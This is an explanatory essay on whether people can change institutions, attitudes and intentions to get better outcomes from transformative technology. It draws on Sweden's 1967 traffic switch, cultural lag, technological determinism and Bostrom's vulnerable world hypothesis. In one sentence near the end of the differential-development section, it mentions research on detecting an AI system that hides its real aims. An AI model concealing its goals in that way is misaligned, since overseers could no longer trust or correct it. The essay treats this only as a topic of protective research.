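# Can human institutions, attitudes and intentions be changed to improve outcomes from transformative technology?

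## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Transformative technologies change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, or give people the power to destroy on a comparable scale. The usual examples are the steam engine and the atomic bomb. People have responded to the dangers partly by trying to restrict the technologies, and partly by trying to change the people who use them and the laws, organizations and shared expectations they act under. Scholars and reformers have argued for at least a century over whether anyone can deliberately make the second kind of change, in time and for the better.

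The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and worked on the American hydrogen bomb, gave one of the clearest early statements of the problem. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that the industrial revolution had a safety margin from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth because it had room to spread. Each improvement in energy or communication covered more territory, and political units grew to match. By 1955, he argued, the effects of technology spanned the earth and had no more room to expand.

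Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints, with a blogger's comments, von Neumann's case against banning dangerous inventions. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". Governments that tried to keep secret military science separate from open science had managed it for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also have to hold worldwide, since every country would gain by breaking it, and a world authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the nations had already settled their quarrels. He also thought no industrial civilization would accept such a ban until the disasters had already happened. He preferred abolishing war, but noted that the revulsion people felt after 1918 had failed to hold twenty years later. He concluded that people would have to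 rely on a long series of small, correct decisions, some new political forms that he did not describe, and the human qualities of "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

Von Neumann thus argues that safety depends on people and their institutions, but he also warns against anyone who sets out to improve them. He wrote that technological change transforms political and social relationships in ways nobody can work out in advance, and that most first guesses are wrong, so one should not take proposed reforms too seriously. His own guesses support this. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would by then be intervening in the climate on a vast scale. As Fabius Maximus points out, neither had happened more than sixty years later.

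### What Sweden changed in 1967

At 5 a.m. on September 3, 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The stakes were much lower than with nuclear weapons, but the example helps distinguish several things that people often confuse.

An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, formal or informal, that people follow largely because they expect others to follow and enforce them. The rule of the road is one example. An *attitude* is a person's settled evaluation of something. Swedish attitudes to driving on the right were hostile, and *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by Baldwin, an American traffic official who witnessed the switch, reports that 83 percent voted in a 1955 referendum to stay on the left. An *intention* is what a person, company or state has decided to do, as distinct from what it values. The Swedish state formed one in May 1963, when Parliament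 voted almost 6 to 1 for the change despite the referendum result. A *social norm* is a shared expectation about what others do and approve of, which can differ from what people privately think.

A Swede who had decided by 1960 that the right was the better side to drive on would still have been safer on the left, because the safer side is whichever one more than half of the oncoming drivers will take, and they were all going to take the left. Even if every driver had privately agreed that the right was better, each would have kept driving on the left until something, such as a public date for the switch, gave them reason to think the others were about to move.

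A six-member national commission ran the preparations for the switch to driving on the right. Road crews put up or replaced about 220,000 signs and painted white markings for the new system beside the yellow ones for the old. Popular Science describes a 32-page pamphlet for every household and a hit song in which a man called Svensson is told to keep to the right. The planners considered letting drivers practice in advance, but decided against it after running simulations in which people who drove on the left, then the right, then the left again made more mistakes than people who had never practiced. The whole country had to switch within a few hours.

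Over the first two months, fatal accidents ran well below the normal rate for the season and accidents as a whole were about average, though opponents had forecast a bloodbath. Experts had expected either a high rate that slowly fell or a moderate one that rose before it fell, and Baldwin found neither forecast entirely right. Nearly two months after the switch, a poll showed 57 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed. Baldwin wondered if this was just acceptance of the inevitable, and it may have been. Still, the law came before public support for it, and opinion then moved a long way in its favor.

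Sweden's switch to driving on the right was easier to sustain than an agreement to give up a weapon, because a country that breaks such an agreement may come out ahead. Once everybody drives on the right, nobody gains by going back, so the rule more or less enforces itself. Sweden also had one parliament with authority over every driver concerned, and no parliament has that authority over every country.

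### Five links

The claim that people can get better outcomes from transformative technology by changing institutions, attitudes and intentions is really a chain of five claims:

1. Outcomes depend on institutions and attitudes as well as on the technology.
2. Institutions and attitudes change.
3. People can change them on purpose.
4. People can do so quickly enough.
5. People can foresee the effects well enough for the change to help on balance.

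Someone can find every link in this chain fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, all five will hold about one time in three. The 80 percent figure is only an illustration, and in practice each link is a matter of degree.

Technological determinists, who hold that technology develops along a largely fixed path and shapes society more than society shapes it, would reject the first link in the chain or one close to it. But there is a decent case for the first link. The scientist Michael Nielsen observes that a pathogen can devastate one population and barely affect another that has immunity, so how dangerous an invention is depends partly on the world it arrives in. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) also points to the past four centuries, in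 which technology gave individuals ever more power to do harm while violence between people fell. A common explanation is that norms and institutions improved faster than weapons did. Nielsen takes from this the idea that a society's institutions "supply" safety, and can supply too little of it. However, the trend alone does not prove the explanation, and four centuries of mostly modest weapons may be a poor guide to the effects of a few very powerful ones.

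Sweden's switch to right-hand traffic shows that a case can satisfy some of the links and fail another. It did well on the third link, because the government replaced the institution it set out to replace. It seems to have done well on the fifth too. Almost all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic but gives the driver dangerous blind spots in left-hand traffic. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, estimates that the switch cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 percent. But Sweden did badly on the fourth link, because the change came some forty years after a member of Parliament first proposed it. Roesel estimates that an earlier switch would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

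### Two problems of timing

In the 1920s the American sociologist William Ogburn called delays of this sort *cultural lag*. He divided culture into its material part (machines, factories, houses) and the customs, laws and beliefs by which people adjust to the material part. The material part usually changes first, and Ogburn traced many social problems to the delay before the customs, laws and beliefs adjust.

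His most detailed example is the industrial accident. Under the old law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue and prove who was at fault. This was tolerable on farms and in small workshops, where accidents were few and employers and workers knew each other. After powered machinery arrived, accidents became far more common, and by 1917 industrial accidents were killing about 28,000 people a year in America. The courts could not cope with the cases, and an Illinois commission found that only 53 percent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. Germany already had a better arrangement in 1884, automatic compensation at the employer's expense, but most American states did not adopt it until the 1910s.

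Ogburn gives practical reasons for such delays. Many state legislatures met only every second year. The workers who needed the law were a different group from the legislators who had to pass it and the owners who would have to pay for it. People also become attached to old rules and see them as right in themselves, which seldom happens with old machines.

The theory's weak point is measurement. Ogburn said that American forest conservation came at least 25 years late, but that figure depends on when conservation ought to have begun, which is partly a judgment about what forests are for. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, argues that the theory appealed to social scientists because it let them take sides on social questions while appearing to measure something. Critics attacked it as subjective, and it faded, apart from a short revival when atomic power arrived.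 Its underlying observation survives in what writers on regulation now call the "pacing problem", meaning that law cannot keep up with innovation.

Starting to adjust earlier would not solve the whole problem. Ogburn accepted that a society might work out its adjustment before the machines came, but thought this would demand a very high degree of planning and prediction. In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, developed this difficulty into a dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This knowledge can take a long time to gain. With asbestos, for example, workers developed lung cancer some twenty years after they began handling it.

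Sweden's switch to driving on the right illustrates one half of the dilemma, that change gets more expensive the longer it is delayed. Officials put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. The estimate for 1967 was over 600 million. Inflation explains some of the increase, but the country had also kept buying buses with doors on the left and building roads for left-hand traffic.

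People disagree about what Collingridge's dilemma recommends. Technology Liberation Front, a blog that campaigns against government control of technology, reads it as an implicit argument for restricting inventions while they are young, and complains that scholars who want this rarely say exactly what they would do. Genus and Stirling find that Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He favored many small units over a few huge ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several options open, even if this meant losing some economies of scale. He distrusted projects with long lead times and heavy specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. He also wanted people to keep monitoring a technology after it was established, because experts can be wrong for a long time. In the 1930s, for example, the findings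 of one leading authority on lead were used to set a safety limit that turned out to be mistaken.

This advice is sensible, and it doesn't require predicting the future. But Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain any influence over it. The advice is also harder to follow for the most destructive technologies, because learning from mistakes requires someone to make a first mistake, and that mistake has to be survivable.

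Together, the two ideas put the fourth and fifth links in conflict. Lag is a reason to act sooner, but acting sooner means acting with less knowledge. Swedish officials in the 1940s could see how right-hand traffic worked across the border, so they had little to learn by waiting. The conflict is sharper when a technology is entirely new, because no other society has experience with it.

### What each kind of evidence can test

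Theory is relevant mostly to the first and third links. An argument can show that under certain conditions competition will defeat a well-meant reform, or that better motives will not be enough without strong enforcement, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis implies. But it cannot show how often those conditions occur.

Long-run data, such as decades of opinion surveys or records of when countries adopted a law, are a direct test of the second link. They also show how fast such changes typically happen, which matters for the fourth. They are much less useful for the third, because a trend looks the same whether someone brought it about or it happened on its own.

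Experiments are best at testing that third link, because the researcher decides who receives the message or the new rule and can compare them with people who did not. They can also reveal some attempts that backfire, which is relevant to the fifth link. But most are small and short. An experiment that persuaded a few thousand Swedes to favor driving on the right would have changed their attitudes without changing which side of the road the country drove on.

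Historical cases test the third, fourth and fifth links together and at full scale, but it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Sweden lowered its speed limits on the same day in 1967 that it switched to driving on the right. Stockholm also added one-way streets and banned most daytime parking downtown, and Baldwin doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of the switch there. Fifty years later, Roesel estimated the national effect by comparing Sweden with a mix of other European countries. Researchers normally choose a mix that matches the reforming country before its reform, then measure how the figures diverge afterward. Roesel did the reverse, matching accident figures from the years after 1967, when Sweden and its neighbors all drove similar cars on the same side, and then measuring how much worse Sweden had done before. This was possible because many countries have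 cars and keep accident statistics, but there are no comparable data for nuclear wars.

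## Theory: does competition leave societies any choice?

Technological determinists reject the first step of the argument, that outcomes depend on institutions and attitudes as well as on the technology. For a long time hardly any scholar admitted to being a determinist. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his thesis on the subject. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he recalled that people in the Cornell department where he began his doctorate had told him determinism was a straw man that nobody took seriously. Eight months after the interview, the founders of an AI company defended a view very close to determinism.

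### The case that the path is fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply there. The argument is still worth considering, because many people with no commercial interest in it believe some version of it.

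Every technology depends on earlier ones, so nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Barnett and his co-authors argue that once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, and often several people make it independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both worked out the process still used to smelt the world's aluminum. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. More recently, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, about two years after enough computing power for it first became available.

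They then argue that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigated fields, cities with streets on a grid, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and his co-authors conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies will find it whatever their culture.

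Their last premise is that bans fail unless the technology has a good substitute. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal, gas and hydroelectric dams. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs out. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition and pressed for official backdoors, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They argue that because AI could in principle do any job, any country that refuses it will quickly fall far behind. They therefore think that full automation is coming and that people can choose only whether to hasten it.

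Barnett and colleagues start by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, since it has been feasible for about a generation and the world has not developed it. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so one generation of restraint proves little. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim a great deal. By the end they defend it only for technologies with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they accept that people may be able to delay even those or regulate their use.

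In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago calls the position unfalsifiable because whenever a society does without a technology, defenders of the position can decide afterward that the technology was never decisive. This criticism is only partly fair. The position would be testable if someone named the decisive technologies in advance, and the Mechanize founders do name one, AI that replaces human labor. But their treatment of cloning fits Drago's criticism. He also points out that a company trying to hire scarce engineers gains if those engineers believe the outcome is settled, and that Marx, who thought the revolution was a law of history, still wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it.

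### How often two people invent the same thing

The sociologist William Ogburn published about 150 cases of simultaneous invention with Dorothy Thomas in 1922, and Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Such lists show that independent invention happens but not how often, because their compilers don't count the inventions that only one person made, as the economist Matt Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?*. From studies that try to measure the frequency, Clancy tentatively estimates that 2 to 3 percent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that a given invention has perhaps an 8 percent chance of being reinvented within ten years.

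Those numbers are surprisingly low. If the 8 percent held decade after decade and the first inventor had missed an invention, there would be only an even chance of someone else making it within about 83 years. That is probably too pessimistic for the inventions that matter most. People stop trying to invent a thing once they can buy it, so many second inventions never happen. Some inventions also attract far more inventors than others. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a count of 23 inventors who made incandescent bulbs before Edison.

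Many technologies depend on earlier ones. A writer in the magazine Asterisk has built a database of more than 1,550 technologies, with over 1,700 links from earlier ones to later ones. But prerequisites only set the earliest date at which a technology can appear. Water clocks are at least 3,500 years old and blown glass about 2,000, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev had a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962.

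Societies also leave inventions unused. The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built wide paved roads. Historians often blame the lack of suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas. The case doesn't clearly support either side. The wheel did appear independently in the Americas, as the Mechanize argument predicts, but nobody there used it for transport, which made it important elsewhere.

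The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought that even the smallest early change would lead to a radically different outcome. In a longer review of the evidence, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology, and finds much to support Gould's answer. New technologies are largely combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. A hypothetical set of 100 components can form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million sets of five. Inventors have searched these combinations haphazardly. The few ideas that get an early lead, often by luck, then attract more work and pull further ahead.

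Several things limit this. Most of the possible combinations may be useless, the regularities of nature are the same for everyone and can be discovered by many routes, and human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. Clancy concludes that people probably have a lot of influence over the timing, order and form of technologies, but suspects the major paradigms will arrive eventually.

This is a judgment that nobody can check by rerunning history. The surviving record probably also makes history look more inevitable than it was. *Resistance Is Futile* quotes the historian Thomas Misa as observing that we see the technologies that won and know little about the alternatives or how people rejected them.

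### How competition could force a choice

Even if every invention were bound to appear, that alone would not force a society to use it. Dafoe proposes a theory, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, to explain why societies often have to adopt technologies they dislike. A group that adopts a useful technology becomes richer or stronger, so its rivals must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen without anyone wanting it. Unlike some older determinists, Dafoe doesn't give technology a will of its own.

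Dafoe describes several levels of selection. A few people can make whatever they like, but if they want their way of life to last and spread, they must compete with others for resources. Over a long enough period, most societies have also faced a military rival. In his thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above both kinds of competition, since a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its land. Defeats can be rare because governments try to anticipate them. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid having to learn from crashes.

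Historians who study one workshop or one city find people with rival visions arguing over designs, and usually conclude that people shape technology. Scholars who compare whole civilizations over centuries find steady trends, and usually conclude the reverse. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that both can be right, just as wind explains the ripples on the sea and the Moon explains the tides. Determinism should therefore be more accurate for a system of rival states over several centuries than for one country over a decade.

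Dafoe looked for a society that had tried to resist the pressure, and settled on Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The regime gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account, Japan then lost the technology for roughly 200 years, though historians dispute how far it gave up guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from America with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannons, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return in a year with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

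Japan is good evidence that competition can end a society's refusal to adopt a technology. It is also evidence that a refusal can last for many generations, at least on an island that is hard to invade. Dafoe says few cases are as clear, because most societies copy their powerful neighbors long before they face military force.

How long a country can hold out against a technology depends on how much it gives up each year. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and the one that abstains grows more slowly, with a gap in annual growth of *g*. After *t* years, its size relative to the other is about e^(−*gt*), which falls to half when *t* = ln 2 / *g*. With a gap of 2 percentage points, that takes about 35 years. With a gap of 20 points, it takes under four, less than one term of many parliaments. For comparison, Sweden took about forty years to get from the first proposal for right-hand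 driving to the switch.

Much of the disagreement about AI is about which of these figures is closer to the truth. A country with half its rival's output can still survive, and many countries live safely beside much larger ones. It may also be able to catch up by copying, as Japan did within a few decades. The danger is greatest when the gap opens so quickly that the rival can exploit it before the country that abstained has time to reconsider.

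### A test on two centuries of data

If competition drives adoption, countries should take up new technology faster when rivalry between states is more intense. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using data on twenty technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

Milner and Solstad model a government under pressure at home. Established firms would lose from a new technology and want the government to block it, while consumers want it. The government weighs what each side offers against the risk of losing a dispute with a foreign power. A dispute arises with probability *p*, and the foreign power's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*γ* and *γ*. When *γ* is small, countries are closely matched, and a small gain in strength makes a country stronger than more of its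 possible rivals. The value of adopting the technology therefore rises with *p*/*γ*, which they define as the competitiveness of the system. The firms' resistance also weakens, because they too would suffer if the country lost.

They measured the concentration of power with a standard index based on each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average, adoption grew by about 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent, so the use of a typical technology would double in about 12 years instead of 16. The estimated effect was larger than that of a similar change in a country's level of democracy. It also grew by about 20 percent when they left out televisions and cash machines, which have little military use. Changes in the concentration of power helped to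 predict changes in adoption one to four years later, but changes in adoption did not help to predict later changes in concentration.

They illustrate the mechanism with Sweden, whose parliament debated and rejected state funding for railroads for more than 25 years. Private schemes failed in the 1840s, and opponents warned that trains might spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railroads to fortifications. People had known for years that trains could move troops, but defense had now become urgent. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building railroads.

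The statistical evidence is weaker than a sample of more than 80,000 observations suggests. All countries face the same distribution of power in a given year, so there are in effect only 188 separate values, which change slowly except for jumps after the largest wars. Across those years, the concentration of power alone accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. But the estimated effect falls by about a third when Milner and Solstad control for the spread of democracy. Their power index also includes steel and energy, which are close to measures of technology, although the results still held when they removed both from the index.

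Even if its findings are right, the study only partly supports determinism. It suggests that rivalry pushes countries toward new technology, as Dafoe's theory predicts. But it also suggests that governments have a lot of influence over when a technology arrives, since Swedish politicians held railroads back for decades. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Competitive pressure also varies. Milner and Solstad point to research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology, despite being bitter rivals in almost everything else. Countries that abstain from a technology together can avoid falling behind as they would if they abstained alone, provided that each can trust the others to keep to the agreement.

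### Timing, order and use

The determinists are probably right that a country acting alone cannot permanently refuse a technology that gives its rivals a large and quick advantage. But people still have a good deal of influence over when the technology arrives, what arrives before it, how it is designed and what it is used for. The Mechanize founders' own case depends on timing. They want automation sooner because it could bring medical cures that extend billions of lives. If timing matters that much, a delay that gives people time to prevent a disaster could also be very valuable.

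Nick Bostrom calls this idea *differential technological development*. Even if every technology will eventually be invented, people can try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them, so that the protection comes first. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which doesn't require a combustion engine and so could have been ready before cars spread, instead of decades later. A vaccine that exists before an outbreak similarly provides protection in advance.

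People can also create a substitute, which is a good answer to the premise about bans. Drago notes that fossil fuels had no competitive alternative for a long time. Governments and investors then paid for renewable energy while it lost money, until it could compete on cost. Deliberate policy thus helped produce the substitute, whereas Barnett and his co-authors treat the existence of a substitute as a given that decides whether restraint is possible.

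Drago thinks that people's choices also sped up AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with pledges from donors who expected no return, and Google published the design behind modern language models, which it could have kept secret. He believes that such decisions brought general intelligence decades closer, which seems too high an estimate. Dafoe points out that some of the key ideas about neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could have experimented with them, so somebody would probably have made the breakthrough before long. On this view, the choices affected when the breakthrough came, but only within a period determined by the price of computing.

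How people use a technology is less constrained still. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but printing had more dramatic effects in Europe, where languages need a few dozen letters rather than thousands of characters. On September 26, 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Competition between the superpowers cannot explain his decision, though it can explain why both had missiles on alert.

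Dafoe supports work on differential development, but he told 80,000 Hours that there are good reasons to doubt how well it can succeed. Someone has to identify two technically possible paths at a point where a little extra effort would determine which one is taken. This is difficult, since anyone who reliably knew the next workable step in a technology could build a business on it. The same person also has to foresee the consequences of each path, including the later inventions it leads to.

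The effort may also replace work that others would have done anyway. Researchers worried about the dangers of advanced AI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies needed something like it to make their products usable, and Dafoe guesses that without the safety researchers it might have arrived roughly two years later. He advises looking for protections that the market will not supply in time, such as ways to detect an AI system that hides its real aims. Customers have little reason to pay for these yet, because the systems that would make them necessary are not on sale.

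## Theory: how much protection would better motives or stronger government give?

Even if people have some influence over when a technology arrives and how others use it, they still have to work out which changes would make them safer. Making people less inclined to do harm could help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many people have the means to cause it. Nick Bostrom worked through these possibilities in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

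### An easy atomic bomb

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have told other physicists why they should keep quiet without spreading the idea. The government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have tried to guess why, and some would have guessed right. After a few cities had been destroyed, states might have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version. Nobody could have known in advance that the physics would make bombs hard to build, so he attributes the actual outcome to luck.

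Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or as a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

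The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

1. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every seriously illegal act before it happens.
2. No world body can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

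Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. He considers four responses: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, policing people far more effectively, and governing the world far more effectively. He rejects a general halt to technological development because it would mean stopping invention almost everywhere and would itself be a catastrophe. He does favor not developing a few technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which could let a country make bomb material in a smaller plant with less energy.

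### What better motives can do

Suppose a new weapon lets almost anyone kill on an enormous scale. Nobody knows beforehand how many people would have to use it to devastate civilization, because nobody knows how destructive it will be. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude for that number as about equally likely, and concludes that halving the number of people willing to use the weapon might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

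He doesn't show the calculation, but a simple example gives the same result. Let *N* be equally likely to fall in any of the six orders of magnitude between one and a million. Catastrophe follows if *M* is at least as large as *N*, which has a probability of

P = log₁₀(*M*) / 6.

If a million people are willing to use the weapon, P is 1. If reformers win over half of them, *M* is 500,000, its logarithm is about 5.7, and P is still about 0.95. This saves civilization only if the weapon needed between 500,000 and a million users, which is a small part of the range. Each further halving of *M* lowers P by another 0.05. To lower P to 0.5, the reformers would have to reduce *M* to 1,000, which means winning over 999 out of every 1,000 people.

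The 10 percent figure assumes a narrower range, with *N* between one and 1,000. Going from 1,000 willing people to 500 then lowers the probability by about 0.10. Even this may overstate the benefit. Bostrom considers weapons with which one person could kill at least a million, so about 1,200 users could kill 15 percent of the present population. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people, would be willing to use such a weapon. If they all succeeded, half as many would still be more than enough to kill that 15 percent.

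This arithmetic is only about whether civilization crosses a threshold, so it leaves out some benefits. Fewer attackers should mean fewer attacks, and each attack prevented could save a million lives. If the first attack comes later, people also have more time to develop a defense. Better motives are even more useful while a weapon is hard to use. If only specialists in one kind of laboratory could make it, employers could screen the applicants. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, American laboratories have more carefully vetted staff who handle dangerous pathogens, although, as Bostrom points out, a determined applicant can look for work in a country with laxer rules.

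Changing motives is much more promising when only a few governments can do the damage. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each side would then have reason to strike before the other did, and mutual fear could start a war that neither wanted. Such a technology would be far less alarming if the two superpowers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the outlook of two governments is hard, but much easier than reforming nearly every potential mass murderer. Each government would also need to recognize the change in the other, since a peaceful country that looks threatening can still provoke an attack.

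In Bostrom's last case, everyone who commits a harmful act gains a little from it. Suppose the act saves each of them some fraction of their annual income, and civilization collapses if half the world's population does it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of 1 percent, or even less, would tempt half of humanity, which fits how little most people give to global charity. Now suppose people become so much more altruistic that it takes 2 percent to tempt them. Someone with an income of $30,000 who used to give in at $300 now holds out until $600. This is a large moral improvement, but it prevents the disaster only if the saving is between 1 and 2 percent. If it is 3 percent, half of humanity would still do it, and if it is half a percent, too few would have done it even before the change.

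Bostrom admits that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good, so charitable giving may be a poor guide to how much they would give up to avoid it. Institutions can also remove the incentive to cause harm without changing anyone's motives. For example, a tax on the harmful act worth 3 percent of income would cancel a 3 percent gain, provided that enough countries agreed to impose it.

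Motives matter least when a disaster is an accident. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. In 1942 some physicists from the same community had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Good intentions would not have helped if the mistake had been in that calculation instead.

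Bostrom concludes that changing motives would at best give very partial protection, but he mentions in a note that an indirect effect could be larger. If many people became slightly more benevolent, they might support stronger institutions, which could then restrain those who had not changed.

### Watching everyone

For weapons that anyone can use, Bostrom considers what he calls preventive policing, in which states watch people closely enough to stop anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. In his illustration, everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. He gave it a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag." Software classifies what the wearer is doing and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then ask for an explanation or send the police.

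He estimates that at about US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, not the price of an existing system. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, a little under half of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2023, so the price is not an obvious obstacle.

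Timing may be a bigger problem. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how to use it to kill millions. Nobody could build a reliable surveillance system in that time, so one would have to exist already. Bostrom suggests that states could build one and leave it mostly unused, but he accepts that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism".

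Policing individuals does little to stop governments that have reasons to attack each other, and it may even make those governments more dangerous. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. To prevent such conflicts, he proposes global governance strong enough to impose a solution, for example by ordering every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and sending inspectors to check. Global governance would also be necessary if one country refused to police a weapon that could kill billions of people worldwide.

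### Could a world government arrive in time?

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) makes the most detailed case for the benefits of such a system. It argues that a world system would make wars between great powers less likely and remove much of the rivalry that leads countries to develop dangerous weapons carelessly in peacetime. The Soviet Union, for instance, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. A world system could also make countries share the cost of solving problems that none will pay to solve alone.

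The philosopher David Thorstad is more skeptical. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so he estimates that a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to protect humanity as the American government has now. Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from ending the rivalry between states rather than from leaders caring about more people. This is a good reply, since a government can care deeply about its citizens and still endanger them by racing a rival.

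It is much less clear that such a system is coming. As evidence that it is, Jebari and Adler cite the growth of international institutions and of trade, which rose from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks that states will never hand their security to institutions that powerful countries use for their own ends. The political scientist Alexander Wendt considers a world state inevitable but guesses that it will take about 200 years, which may be too slow. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed the same in the next century, the chance of such a catastrophe before Wendt's world state appeared would be about 31 percent.

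### The dangers of stronger government

Bostrom says he is not judging whether surveillance and world government would be desirable overall, and he leaves out most of their drawbacks because he considers them well known. He does briefly list some dangers. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unpopular beliefs and ways of life. If a bad ideology or a narrow interest group captured a world government, no rival country would remain to show that something else worked better, and the capture might be permanent.

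The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects to leaving aside the drawbacks of stronger government. He argues that scholars who look for its new and unfamiliar benefits should look equally hard for new and unfamiliar harms. He also cites the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law, since it is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause.

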